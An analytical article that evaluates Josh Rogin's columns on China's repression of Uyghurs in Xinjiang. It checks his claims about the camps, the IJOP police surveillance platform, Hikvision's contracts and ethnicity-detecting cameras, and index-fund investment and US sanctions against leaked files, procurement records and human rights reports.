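# Josh Rogin on Chinese surveillance technology and repression in Xinjiang

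## Josh Rogin and his 2018 column on Xinjiang

Josh Rogin is an American journalist who writes on foreign policy and national security. In Washington Post columns from 2018 on, he described China's detention and electronic surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of the country's northwest, and urged the United States to penalise those responsible. He started at the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun, later reported for Congressional Quarterly, Foreign Policy, Newsweek and The Daily Beast, and joined the Post from Bloomberg in 2016. He is now Lead Global Security Analyst at Washington Post Intelligence, according to the McCain Institute's *Josh Rogin*. The Milken Institute's *Yun-Hee Kim* describes the service as producing analysis for professional readers.

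Rogin's book *Chaos Under Heaven*, published in March 2021, is about how the first Trump administration made its China policy. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of the book, Rogin argues that the administration was right to confront Beijing over trade and security, but that feuds among its officials made the effort chaotic. Blanchette, a China specialist at a Washington think tank, traces Rogin's interest in China to 2003 in his review, *China’s aggression and the Trump administration’s shortsightedness*. Rogin was then a paalegal and came across State Department documents on Chinese support for Sudan's government during the genocide in Darfur, a discovery he calls his "awakening". Blanchette admired the reporting from inside the administration but found the history thin, especially on the Obama years. The book focuses on Washington rather than Xinjiang, which Blanchette's long review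 never mentions.

Rogin's August 2018 column already contained most of his argument about Xinjiang. His later columns on the subject took up American investment in Chinese surveillance companies and penalties for those companies. His other work for the Post seems to have ranged widely. *Джош Рогин*, the Russian site InoSMI's list of the pieces it has translated, includes one from 2021 on a possible boycott of the Beijing Olympics and one from October 2026 on the Finnish president's friendship with Donald Trump.

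### Xinjiang and the camps

Xinjiang is about the size of Alaska. The Qing empire conquered it in the 1750s and then faced numerous rebellions there, according to Origins' *Xinjiang*. Schluessel, a historian of modern China, writes that there are roughly eleven million Uyghurs, who speak a language close to Turkish and have a history of political independence. Uyghurs make up around 46 percent of the region's population, according to ChinaFile's *‘Reeducating’ Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2019). Kazakhs, Kyrgyz and Han Chinese, the country's majority, also live there.

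Since 2017 the Chinese authorities have held very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps without trial. Chen Quanguo, who ran the Communist Party in Tibet before he took over in Xinjiang, is the official most closely tied to the campaign. Commonweal reports that he recruited more than ninety thousand security agents between 2016 and 2017, and quotes his order, from leaked files, to "round up everyone who should be rounded up". Sayragul Sauytbay, an ethnic Kazakh and former kindergarten principal who had fled to Kazakhstan, was one of the first people to describe a camp in public. She told a court there in July 2018 that officials had sent her to teach in a "training center" with 2,500 inmates, which she called a prison in the mountains.

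The figures for how many people the camps held are outside estimates. ChinaFile's *How Should the World Respond to Intensifying Repression in Xinjiang?* (2018), published two months before Rogin's column, gave a range from several hundred thousand to more than a million. Commonweal later gave a figure of 1.5 million.

Beijing describes its measures as counterterrorism, a response to a series of terror attacks for which it blames Uyghurs. There has been real violence. Feng (2026), in *From Xinjiang to the Front Lines of Syria*, interviewed the second-in-command of the largest Uyghur militia in Syria, whose story centres on the summer of 2009. That June, false rumours of rape set off a brawl at a toy factory in southern China in which more than 120 people were hurt, most of them Uyghurs, and two Uyghur men died. Unrest followed in July in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. But the militia and the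 unrest are a poor explanation for the camps, which treated ordinary religious belief as an offence. Detainees had to disavow their Islamic beliefs, criticise themselves and their relatives, and thank the Party.

### What the column reports and what it asserts

The column appeared on 2 August 2018 under the headline "Ethnic cleansing makes a comeback — in China". Gulf News reprinted it in full as *How ethnic cleansing makes a comeback*. A hearing the week before at the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a body of American lawmakers and officials that monitors human rights in China, prompted the column. Nearly all of Rogin's named sources spoke at the hearing.

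Rogin opens with the camps, writing that hundreds of thousands "and perhaps millions" of innocent people were in detention, that thousands had disappeared, and that there were credible reports of torture and death. The government says that it is fighting terrorism and extremism, he writes, while Uyghurs say that they are resisting an attempt to crush their religion and culture. He gives no source for his detention figures. The lower one was in line with researchers' estimates that summer, but "perhaps millions" went beyond the published range. As evidence that the camps exist, he points to satellite images of construction, public advertisements for building contracts, and witnesses. These were sound kinds of evidence, though he cites no particular image, tender or study. A UN panel gave his account stronger support later that month. In words quoted by Tharoor, another Post writer, Xinjiang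 had come to resemble "a massive internment camp, shrouded in secrecy".

Rogin then writes that, outside the camps, the authorities had destroyed thousands of religious buildings, banned long beards and many Muslim names, and forced people to eat pork. They were also building crematoria, which he interprets as an attack on the Uyghur custom of burial. Here too, he names no source.

The passage on surveillance is two sentences long and makes two main claims. The first is that the state collects identity-card records, movements through checkpoints, images for facial recognition, and DNA from millions of people. Josh Chin and Liza Lin, two Wall Street Journal reporters whose book Coda Story discusses, later described much the same set of tools. Rogin's second claim is that the authorities feed the data into "an artificial-intelligence machine that rates people's loyalty to the Communist Party",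 and that the purpose is to control every aspect of their lives. This claim is far more specific, because it requires that the separate streams of data meet in one system, that the system gives each person a rating, and that it rates political loyalty rather than, for example, suspected criminality. Checkpoint cameras are not evidence for any of that, and Rogin cites no document, engineer or official in support. The claim has to be checked against police files and procurement records, most of which came to light after he wrote.

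Rogin's account of the families of people abroad is better supported, because he cites a witness. Gulchehra Hoja is an American citizen who worked for the Uyghur service of Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Rogin reported that more than two dozen of her relatives were in the camps, including her elderly parents and her brother. He quoted her testimony that even if the authorities released them, they would "still live under a constant threat".

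Nordlinger (2026), a friend of Hoja's, tells the story at greater length in *A Uyghur Family*. In January 2018 Hoja published an interview with a camp survivor, Omurbek Eli, and three days later the authorities rounded up 25 of her relatives. Her mother spent about two months in prison. Her brother, Kaisar, whom the police arrested several times, spent three and a half years there. Her father, however, escaped detention because he was in hospital after a stroke. If Nordlinger is right, Rogin had one detail wrong, but the substance of his account holds. Both give the same number of relatives, and the three-day interval makes coincidence hard to believe. Kaisar and his father both died in the late summer of 2026.

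Rogin presents Hoja's case as proof that China was exporting its repression "to the United States and around the world". The case shows Beijing reaching a critic in America through her relatives in China. It does not show whether other governments buy Chinese surveillance equipment or copy how China uses it. Rogin comes closer to that question near the end of the column, when he accuses China of using its seats at the United Nations to rewrite human rights norms for the benefit of other dictatorships.

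### The remedies

Rogin reports, with evident approval, that Marco Rubio, then a senator and the commission's chairman, had called on American companies to stop selling China items used for repression, including DNA technologies and video surveillance tools. Rogin himself adds that the administration could use the Global Magnitsky Act, which allows financial sanctions on foreigners for serious human rights abuses, and names Chen as "one obvious target". Kelley Currie, an American diplomat at the United Nations, made the comparison with Mao's Cultural Revolution and demanded that China free the detainees, but Rogin attributes no proposal for sanctions to her.

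Rogin argues most directly for public criticism. He wrote that China's main vulnerability is its "obsession with its international reputation", so calling out the abuses publicly and directly to the Chinese government is "key". He gives no evidence for this, and public criticism has had mixed results since then.

Beijing plainly cared how the camps looked. Officials at first denied that they existed. ChinaFile's *China’s Government Has Ordered a Million Citizens to Occupy Uighur Homes* (2018) noted that by October 2018 the government had changed its name for them from "transformation through education centers" to "counter-extremism training centers" and then, amid international criticism, to "vocational training centers". Beijing could also answer criticism in kind. ChinaFile's *Why Aren’t More Countries Confronting China over Xinjiang?* (2020) describes how the UN representatives of 22 mostly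 European countries signed a letter against arbitrary detention in Xinjiang in July 2019, and four days later 37 other countries signed a letter rejecting it.

Detention in the camps declined after peaking in 2019, when foreign criticism was loud. This would be good evidence for Rogin's view if repression as a whole had eased. But Zubayra Shamseden and Peter Irwin, two advocates of Uyghur rights, write in ChinaFile's *The Global Cost of Ignoring Xinjiang* (2026) that the authorities ran a parallel campaign of prosecutions and prison sentences, often on broad security charges. They add that governments that once spoke plainly now say little or nothing. One can safely conclude only that criticism changed what Beijing called the camps, and possibly how it held people.

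Rogin was also appealing to a divided administration. His book describes "superhawks", "hardliners", a "Wall Street clique" and an "Axis of Adults" competing for the president's approval. Trump's own view may have been the largest obstacle. The Bulwark cites former national security adviser John Bolton's report that Trump gave his blessing to China's treatment of the Uyghurs. International exposure of the repression was unlikely to achieve what Rogin wanted if the American president privately approved of China's actions.

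### The dispute over "ethnic cleansing"

The headline caused more argument than anything in the text. "Ethnic cleansing" is not a separate crime in international law, and no treaty defines it. The usual definition comes from a UN commission of experts on the wars in the former Yugoslavia, which in 1993 described it as making an area ethnically homogeneous by using force or intimidation to remove people of particular groups. That definition centres on removal, and the American organisation Freedom House uses the phrase in a similar sense in *As Global Democracy Retreats, Ethnic Cleansing Is on the Rise*, where it ties the phrase to "forced demographic change" and counts 11 countries with some form of it in 2018, up from three in 2005.

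The facts Rogin reports do not fit that definition well. He describes a state that locks Uyghurs up inside Xinjiang and attacks their religion and customs, but he never reports in the column that it is driving them out.

Later the same month, Jerome Cohen, an American scholar of Chinese law, wrote in *How to describe what's happening in Xinjiang?* that the column had "provoked quite a lot of discussion" over the phrase "ethnic cleansing". He sided with Rogin, though he doubted that any words could adequately cover so many forms of repression. He thought the phrase should not be confined to its notorious past uses, since what was under way was "the attempted destruction of an ethnic group". He considered the attempt about as likely to succeed as efforts to "convert" gay people to heterosexuality, and suggested, apparently half seriously, that those efforts might supply better vocabulary. Cohen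 also mentioned reports, absent from Rogin's column, that the authorities were moving large numbers of Uyghurs from certain areas to places outside Xinjiang. If accurate, those reports would bring the case nearer to the narrow definition of ethnic cleansing, and they would have supported Rogin's argument better than some of what he included.

A writer in The Diplomat (2018) argued that foreign policy normally weighs interest against risk, but that crimes against humanity are different, and that demanding inspections without following up would amount to recognising China's right to commit ethnic cleansing. Anyone who accepts such a label on those terms has largely accepted the case for acting, whatever the risk, which is a good reason to be strict about when it applies.

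Other writers took up the phrase, among them Daniel Bessner and Isaac Stone Fish in The Nation in January 2019. The Post's editorial board was more careful in August 2018. In the passage that Tharoor quoted, it wrote that the campaign "rivals" ethnic cleansing, using the phrase as a comparison rather than a description.

In 2021 the State Department went further than Rogin had and called the persecution genocide, which the 1948 Genocide Convention defines by the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The UN human rights office was more cautious than Rogin, finding in 2022 that the abuses "may" constitute crimes against humanity. China Law & Policy attacked that wording as too weak and objected that the office had left out possible genocide, although preventing births within a group is among the acts the convention covers.

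"Cultural genocide" would have been the closer term for what Rogin described in 2018, though the Genocide Convention leaves it out. It means the attempt to end a people's distinct language, faith and customs, whether or not anyone expels them. The Post's opinion pages were using the term by October 2023, in *In China’s Uyghur genocide, another voice silenced*.

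## What leaked files, procurement records and product tests show about surveillance in Xinjiang

Human Rights Watch, a research and campaigning organisation, had already publicly described something like Rogin's loyalty-rating "machine" when he wrote his column. In February 2018 it reported on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police programme in Xinjiang that pooled data on residents and picked out people for officers to investigate. That report relied mostly on procurement documents. The organisation later learned far more from a copy of the mobile app that police and other officials use to communicate with the platform.

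### How the police platform works

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019, reports what Cure53, a security company in Berlin, found when it took apart a version of the app dated November 2017. Cure53 read the source code and rebuilt many of the app's screens, and someone who knew the app recognised the screenshots. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, had developed the app, and another CETC subsidiary supplied the platform.

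Some of the data reach the platform automatically from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations and "wifi sniffers", devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. The platform also seems to draw on records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. Officials type in the rest, often during home visits. They record each person's height, blood type, car colour, religious and political status, bank account, relatives and contacts abroad. The platform links all of these data to the person's national identity card number, so police can connect a car on the road to a person's phone and family.

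Alerts usually start with an irregularity, such as a phone that drops off the network, a household that uses an unusual amount of electricity, or a person who leaves their home district without permission or stays abroad "too long". Officers also receive orders to investigate people merely because a family member has a new phone number. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many of the virtual private networks that people use to get round censorship. Some religious acts, such as preaching the Quran without authorisation, also trigger alerts, but most triggers are unrelated to religion or ethnicity.

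Since July 2016, petrol stations in Xinjiang have read each car's number plate, and drivers have had to swipe their identity cards before filling up. The platform compares the driver with the car's registered owner. If the two differ, it sends an alert to an officer, who has to find out why, choose a reason from a menu and decide whether the case needs further investigation. For alerts about unusual electricity use, the menu includes new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation". In some kinds of case, the officer also searches the person's phone and records their bank details and relatives, which adds to the data on the platform.

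Equipment at checkpoints can recognise people by identity card, face or phone, sometimes without their knowledge. The source code contains three possible instructions to the officer: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

Former residents' stories fit this design. A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin said that an official phoned her mother and asked how long she had had her phone number. Her mother said 11 years, the official told her it was seven, and she got frightened and hung up. She then got a new SIM card with her son's identity card and used it to call Aylin. Two days later, the authorities detained mother and son over it. The app flags mismatches between a phone and its user for officers to investigate, though Aylin's story doesn't prove that the platform alerted the authorities in this case.

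Human Rights Watch had no password and never connected to the servers, so it saw the app's forms but no real entries. The central system remained "largely a black box". Human Rights Watch also had to correct its report after Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company, objected to a passage about its software. The Megvii code in the app turned out not to work.

### Does it rate loyalty?

The app supports Rogin on one important point, that separate streams of data meet in one system. But "rates people's loyalty" is a poor description of what the system then does. Human Rights Watch describes a long list of specific circumstances, each of which can prompt an officer to visit someone, but no loyalty score.

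A few related practices might explain the phrase. Human Rights Watch reports that the authorities restrict people's movements to different degrees according to how threatening they appear, which implies some kind of grading. Amnesty International's *Leaked Chinese government documents* mentions a points system, but it was for evaluating people already in the camps. The app itself does give scores, but to officials, based on how well they complete their tasks.

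The term "artificial intelligence" is also only partly accurate. Cameras that recognise faces or number plates use it, but much of the platform seems to run on simple conditional rules (if the driver is not the owner, investigate the driver). Human Rights Watch suspected that the platform was less sophisticated than the authorities advertised. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, citing leaked intelligence briefings, calls it an AI-powered platform that purports to predict crimes, but those briefings are better evidence of what officials believed about the system than of how its software reached a result.

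The platform in the app depends on an enormous amount of human work, whereas a machine that scored everyone's loyalty would need little. The Xinjiang authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch households since 2014, and one complained that colleagues' eyes were red with tiredness from keeping up with the work the platform generated. People also decided whom to detain, under orders to detain widely. Still, Rogin was more accurate about the system's purpose than about how it worked. Few of the triggers have any clear connection with terrorism, and a system that treats a long trip abroad or a foreign messaging app as grounds for suspicion is checking for obedience of some kind. Beijing says its systems target terrorists "with precision", and in March 2019 it said it had arrested nearly 13,000 of them in Xinjiang since 2014.

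### What the leaked files add

Software can show what officers were told to do, but the leaks are better evidence of how often they did it. The China Cables, classified documents that reached journalists through an exiled Uyghur and were published in November 2019, include briefings on the platform's output. According to the ICIJ, the platform flagged hundreds of thousands of people for investigation merely for using certain popular phone apps.

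The Intercept (2021) reported on a police database from Urumqi that contains millions of text messages, along with call records, contact lists and banking records. It also lists former residents whom the police had flagged as terrorists after they applied for asylum abroad, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that the surveillance is precise.

The Xinjiang Police Files give the broadest view of a single place. An anonymous hacker broke into the police computers of two counties, Konasheher (Shufu in Chinese) and Tekes, and passed tens of thousands of files to Adrian Zenz, a researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) describes spreadsheets with the personal details of about 286,000 people, nearly the whole population of Konasheher. Between 12.3 and 12.7 percent of the county's ethnic minority adults were in a camp, detention centre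 or prison in 2018. Zenz puts the county's rate of confinement at over 64 times China's national imprisonment rate. The files also include more than 5,000 photographs of people the police had taken in, 2,884 of whom Zenz could confirm were detainees.

Stolen files from an unknown person warrant some suspicion, and Zenz's employer is not neutral. Zenz checked the files against one another and against earlier leaks, compared camera data in the photographs, and matched buildings to satellite images. He concedes that someone who wanted to discredit research on Xinjiang could forge documents to match what is already public, but argues that only the Chinese government could have produced so much material of this kind, including hundreds of portraits of police officers. Thirteen media organisations also made their own checks. The files are probably genuine. It is harder to know how well they represent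 the whole region, because the 12 percent figure is for one county in one year and can't simply be applied elsewhere.

Information Age highlights one of the people in the photographs, Rahile Omer, whom the authorities first detained when she was 14. The platform had notified a police officer about her. The article also notes that the Chinese government denies all allegations of human rights abuses.

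### One car in Shufu

IPVM, an American trade publication that covers the surveillance industry, searched the police files for evidence about Hikvision. Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022) reports its findings, including a case from Shufu county in 2018. A Hikvision camera filmed the number plate of a Uyghur man's car, and software checked the plate against a database and matched it to his identity number. An alert then went automatically to the nearest police station, marking him for "immediate arrest".

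His offence was having links abroad. Under a campaign that began around 2017, police had orders to question every Uyghur with a history of foreign travel and to send to a camp anyone "for whom suspected terrorism cannot be ruled out". The camera only read a number plate, as cameras do in many countries, and the number mattered because of a policy decision.

The case matters because two separate sources agree. "Immediate arrest" is one of the three instructions that Human Rights Watch had found in the app's source code, and links abroad are among the relationships that the app treats as a problem. Setiwaldi (2023), in *Surveillance Tech Series*, a briefing for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, says the police report identified the camera by a "Hikvision Device ID". The Axios account of this man ends with the alert, but it adds that IPVM tied Hikvision footage to the detention of specific people.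 Hikvision had earlier called such reports "unsubstantiated", and neither the company nor the Chinese embassy in Washington responded to Axios about this one.

### Hikvision's contracts

Hikvision, like the platform, comes from the CETC group. A CETC research institute founded the company in 2001, and by 2023 five state-owned corporations held over 40 percent of its shares, according to Setiwaldi. A CETC subsidiary remains the controlling shareholder.

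Hikvision's contracts show how much the company knew, which the police files leave unclear. In *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses*, published by IPVM in May 2022, Healy describes five projects that Hikvision agreed with Xinjiang police authorities in 2017, worth about $275 million in total. Under this kind of contract, the company designs, builds and finances a system, then runs it for years. The Moyu county project included some 35,000 cameras, surveillance of a camp, and facial recognition at all 967 mosques, with Hikvision operating the system until 2035. The Pishan county contract also covers a camp and runs until 2040.

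Hikvision told Reuters in 2019 that it didn't know where and how its products were being used. That may well be true of cameras it sells through distributors, but it isn't believable for a system the company has agreed to operate. Fraser Sampson, then the British government's surveillance camera commissioner, made this point to Hikvision in 2021, calling the projects "very clearly a joint enterprise arrangement". Hikvision replied that it was not competent to judge whether abuses were taking place in Xinjiang.

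Hikvision's main defence is a review it commissioned in 2019 from Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues. The company has released only one passage, in which Prosper finds that it did not enter the five projects intending "to knowingly engage in human rights abuses". Drawing on a leaked recording of a private company meeting, Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023) reports that the company had known since at least 2020 that some of the contracts were a problem because they referred to targeting Uyghurs as a group. In remarks that Setiwaldi quotes, Prosper still says he doesn't hold the company responsible, but he adds that it missed warning signs. The recording doesn't contradict his finding on intent, but it seriously weakens any claim that the company was unaware of the problem.

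Hikvision has accused IPVM of bullying and undeclared lobbying. IPVM replies that it takes no advertising and is funded by subscriptions. The dispute casts little doubt on the five projects, since Hikvision lists them in its own financial reports. It matters more where Healy relies on weaker evidence. In one tender from the Aksu area, officials wrote that "most of" Xinjiang's county and city command centres for "stability maintenance" use Hikvision's platform. But they were justifying buying from Hikvision without competition, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

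### What the authorities bought

Single contracts can't show whether Xinjiang is typical. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) addressed that question using some 76,000 procurement notices from all over China, dated between 2004 and May 2020. Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg searched public notices for words connected with surveillance, then read many of the attached documents closely. One of their three case studies covered a county in Xinjiang. The number of notices grew by nearly 1,900 percent between 2010 and 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*. Yet the study found that coordination among the equipment was "partial at best" and its effectiveness uncertain. The China Project stated the same conclusion in the headline *China’s invasive surveillance state is not yet a panopticon*.

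This helps correct the idea that the state sees everything, but it applies to China as a whole. Xinjiang connected its systems more than other regions did, though even there the connections were limited. When a phone or car disappears from the network, an officer using the IJOP app can choose from several explanations, including that it has left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch reasoned that a platform connected to the rest of the country would already have that information.

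Officials wrote the procurement notices to buy things, not to persuade foreigners, which is their strength as evidence. But the notices don't show whether the equipment arrived, whether it worked, or whether anyone looked at the screens. ChinaFile turned to them because reporting inside China had become so difficult, and for the same reason it could not fill these gaps with first-hand reporting. Two years later, Qian, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China’s Expanding Surveillance State*, worked through more than 100,000 bidding documents and concluded that the state's ambition to collect personal data was greater than anyone outside had known. Such documents can establish that ambition, but not whether the state fulfilled it.

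The largest collection of records so far comes from C4ADS, a research organisation in Washington. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) compares Xinjiang with Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that the collection contains more than 300,000 government and company records, which C4ADS found by searching for terms commonly used in the security system. The police are the main buyers and are acquiring biometric equipment that uses AI. They buy mostly through Chinese distributors, especially the three big telecommunications companies. Hikvision remains a major manufacturer of the equipment despite American sanctions.

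Kondi treats Tibet as the prototype for this kind of surveillance and Xinjiang as where the authorities expanded it. The small street-corner police stations that now cover Xinjiang fit this account, since Chen Quanguo brought them from Tibet. The same equipment has also turned up in Inner Mongolia, which is more surprising because the people there are not among the groups that the Party officially ranks as its worst enemies.

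### Cameras that pick out Uyghurs

Rogin wrote about facial recognition but not about software that sorts faces by ethnicity. Most of the evidence for such software appeared after his column, and much of it comes from Hikvision's own publicity. In November 2019 IPVM found a camera advertised on the company's Chinese website as able to analyse a person's sex, skin colour and ethnicity, "such as Uyghurs, Han", with at least 90 percent accuracy. Earlier that year Hikvision had told the New York Times that it began phasing out such functions in 2018. Healy also names Hikvision as a co-author of three official technical standards, one national and two local, that include ethnicity among the attributes for police systems to record.

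Hikvision said again in July 2022 that it had stopped. That December, the government of Chengmai county awarded a $6 million contract that specified Hikvision facial recognition with Uyghur detection, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). The company has now made two such statements, and two documents contradict them, so its word on this subject is very weak evidence.

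The 90 percent figure comes from the seller, and a contract shows only that a buyer wanted the function, so neither establishes how well the software works. Only a test on a large and varied set of faces could show how often it mistakes a Uyghur for a Kazakh or a Han Chinese.

Chengmai is on the island of Hainan, at the other end of the country from Xinjiang, and Healy also cites tenders from Guangxi, Jiangsu and Gansu. An alert for every Uyghur face would single out each Uyghur visitor to a southern county where hardly any Uyghurs live, but it would be useless to police in Xinjiang, where nearly half the population is Uyghur. These cameras are therefore stronger evidence of ethnic profiling across China than of how the authorities chose people for the camps.

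In its 2022 assessment of Xinjiang, the UN human rights office called the surveillance "highly invasive" and "likely to be discriminatory", as quoted by IPVM. The caution in the second phrase is reasonable, partly because the evidence on the IJOP includes rules that are neutral on paper, such as one about electricity meters. The discrimination lies largely in who is detained, and the Konasheher spreadsheets are stronger evidence of that than the IJOP app.

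### The system in 2025 and 2026

The Xinjiang Police Files end in 2018, and the Urumqi database dates from 2019 at the latest. Zenz writes that in October 2019 the Xinjiang authorities ordered local offices to clean up their data, move files to secure or offline systems, and remove lists showing people's detention status. ChinaFile's *Return of the Pekingologist* (2026) describes a wider loss of access, in which archives and fieldwork have become less open to researchers and data security laws treat routine research as possible espionage. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the platform still follows the rules in the 2017 app, or how many alerts it sends.

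C4ADS (2026) reported in May that, according to Xinjiang government procurement records from 2024 and 2025, American and Taiwanese technology was still reaching the region's surveillance systems. The records cover new data centres and the digitisation of hospitals, schools and courts. They also include surveillance triggers based on signs of ethnic identity. People whom the authorities class as high risk can face interrogation, coercive labour or detention. If officials use the systems as the records describe, the design has changed since 2017, when most triggers were ethnically neutral. A "high risk" label would also be closer to the rating Rogin described than anything Human Rights Watch found in the app, though it would still be a rating of danger to the state rather than loyalty to the Party.

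## Sanctions, the Entity List and American money in Hikvision

Ten months after his column on the camps, Rogin (2019) argued in *China’s infiltration of U.S. capital markets is a national security concern* that index funds were making Americans unknowingly pay for Chinese repression with their savings. The column ran in the Post on 13 June 2019, and Newsday reprinted it.

An index is a published list of shares, each with a weight, and an index fund buys the listed shares in those proportions. Rogin criticized MSCI, a New York company that compiles some of the most widely used indexes. He wrote that it would quadruple its mainland Chinese holdings that year and so send about $80 billion of "U.S. cash" into China. Nearly $14 trillion in American funds followed MSCI's indexes or measured their performance against them, so asset managers across the country would have to buy more Chinese shares.

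Rogin discussed Hikvision in the column because of Rubio, who had written to MSCI the day before to ask how it vetted the Chinese companies in its indexes. "Wall Street is making Americans fund China's internal repression," Rogin wrote. He also saw a conflict of interest if millions of Americans owned Hikvision shares, because they could lose money whenever their government punished the company.

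MSCI replied that it had consulted institutional investors extensively and that a benchmark should not be "constrained by specific investor opinions, preferences or constraints". An index is supposed to reflect a market regardless of opinions about the companies in it.

### How a new weight makes a fund buy

MSCI changed the "inclusion factor" for A shares, which trade on mainland Chinese exchanges. The factor is the fraction of a company's eligible market value that the index counts. MSCI (2019) announced in February that it would raise the factor from 5 to 20 percent in three steps. MSCI doesn't hold Chinese shares itself, although Rogin's wording implied that it did.

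Suppose an index counts shares worth $1,000 billion, and one Chinese company has $100 billion of eligible shares. At a factor of 5 percent, the index counts $5 billion of the company's shares, which gives it a weight of 0.5 percent. A $10 billion fund that tracks the index therefore holds $50 million of them. At 20 percent, the index counts $20 billion, and the company's weight rises to about 2 percent. The fund now needs about $200 million of the shares, so it has to buy about $150 million more, without anyone there having decided that the company is a good investment. Unless savers are adding new money, the fund pays for the shares by selling a little of everything else it holds.

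Rogin described this mechanism correctly but misread the $80 billion. Caixin Global's *MSCI Raises Weighting for China Stocks in Its Indexes* (2019) reported a matching estimate by MSCI's head of research for Asia Pacific, which covered money from all over the world. Campos and Shen, in *MSCI to quadruple weighting of China A-shares in its global benchmarks*, likewise wrote of "foreign inflows", not American ones. Most of the money was also voluntary. JP Morgan expected $85 billion, according to Yicai Global's *MSCI's China Decision May Entice Inflows of as Much as USD85 Billion*, but only about $14.2 billion of it would be passive, and the rest would come from managers who choose their own shares. So the change forced perhaps a sixth of the purchases, and Americans would make only some of those.

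The House Select Committee on the CCP's *How American Financial Institutions Provide Billions of Dollars to PRC Companies*, published in April 2024, shows that the change barely raised China's overall weight in MSCI's Emerging Markets Index. A shares went from 0.72 to 3.33 percent of the index, but other Chinese shares fell from 30.20 to 28.60 percent, so China's total rose by about one percentage point. The committee wanted to show that the low factor for A shares had never protected American savers, who already owned plenty of Chinese companies through Hong Kong. It also found that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, had opposed raising the factor to 20 percent and suggested 10, although MSCI had reported "overwhelming support" from investors.

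Rogin's argument is stronger for Hikvision than for China as a whole, because Hikvision's shares trade in Shenzhen and so belonged to the group whose index weight rose. But in December 2020 Hikvision was one of ten Chinese securities that together made up 0.28 percent of MSCI's broadest emerging-markets index. A saver with $10,000 in a fund that tracked the index had only $28 in all ten combined.

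"Fund" is also too strong a word for most of these purchases. When an index fund buys existing Hikvision shares, the money goes to the seller. Hikvision benefits indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later. Rogin's other argument, about a conflict of interest, doesn't depend on any of this and is sounder.

### Rogin's columns from 2020 to 2022

Rogin wrote about index funds again in a column early in 2020. Frank Gaffney, a hawkish commentator who praised the column in a podcast, reported that Rogin called them "an even bigger financial threat" than the new coronavirus. Rogin also quoted Robert O'Brien, then Trump's national security adviser, who didn't see why Americans should be "underwriting the Chinese defense industry".

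In August, *Americans shouldn’t be forced to invest in China’s military* (Rogin, 2020) discussed a state-owned company that had built artificial islands in the South China Sea. The State and Commerce departments had just penalised the company, but Rogin pointed out that it could still raise billions from American investors. He overstated the penalties when he wrote that American firms could no longer work with it, since the Commerce Department had only restricted exports. But he was right that the company could still raise money from American investors, as could Hikvision.

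Rogin's later columns were less about cameras. In *The Uyghur genocide university divestment movement is here*, Rogin (2021) took up the campaign to make universities sell such investments, and complained that Congress would not pass a bill against Uyghur forced labour. Congress passed it the next month. The law presumes that anything made in Xinjiang involves forced labour, and bars it from the United States unless the importer proves otherwise. In *Biden is under pressure to go soft on China’s genocide*, written when the law took effect, Rogin (2022) urged the administration to enforce it in full. He feared that officials who wanted China's cooperation on climate change would weaken it, and noted that the White House had just waived tariffs for two years on solar panels with parts from Xinjiang.

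### Export limits and investment bans

The government restricted exports first. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put Hikvision and seven other Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, along with 20 police bodies in Xinjiang, including a police college, citing their part in "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance". The State Department announced visa restrictions on Chinese officials the next day, as The Hill's *Sanctions are a useful, but insufficient, step to aid China’s Muslim minority* noted. In 2018 Rogin had backed Rubio's call for American companies to stop selling China tools of repression. The Entity List partly does this by requiring American companies to get a licence before sending listed organisations goods or technology that fall under US export rules. It doesn't stop anyone from buying a listed company's products or shares.

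Commerce later added five of Hikvision's subsidiaries in Xinjiang to the Entity List. Wang reported in *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist* that the department also confirmed protecting human rights worldwide as grounds for listing. The confirmation removed some doubt about the purpose of the list, which had begun as a national security tool.

Trump closed much of the investment gap on 12 November 2020 with an executive order that barred Americans from buying shares in companies the government had tied to China's military, including Hikvision. MSCI (2020) announced a month later that it would delete ten securities, including Hikvision's, from its main indexes in early January. BusinessWorld's *MSCI chops Chinese firms from some of its global indexes* explained that funds tracking those indexes then had to sell. MSCI reasoned that the shares were no longer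 investable because Americans couldn't buy them and foreigners who relied on American banks and brokers would struggle to. It also launched parallel indexes that kept the shares. In a statement quoted by ETF Stream, Hikvision said it had tried to "correct misunderstandings" about its business.

Biden replaced the order in June 2021 with a ban covering 59 companies, again including Hikvision. The South China Morning Post described the list as a mix of oil companies, aerospace firms and telecommunications giants. The new order also let the Treasury name companies whose surveillance technology aided repression, even if they had no military ties.

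The Treasury used that power in December 2021 against SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company, citing software that could identify Uyghurs. SenseTime postponed its initial public offering in Hong Kong and completed it later that month without American investors. The money from such an offering goes to the company itself, so a ban on American buyers could deprive a surveillance company of cash in a way that selling existing Hikvision shares could not.

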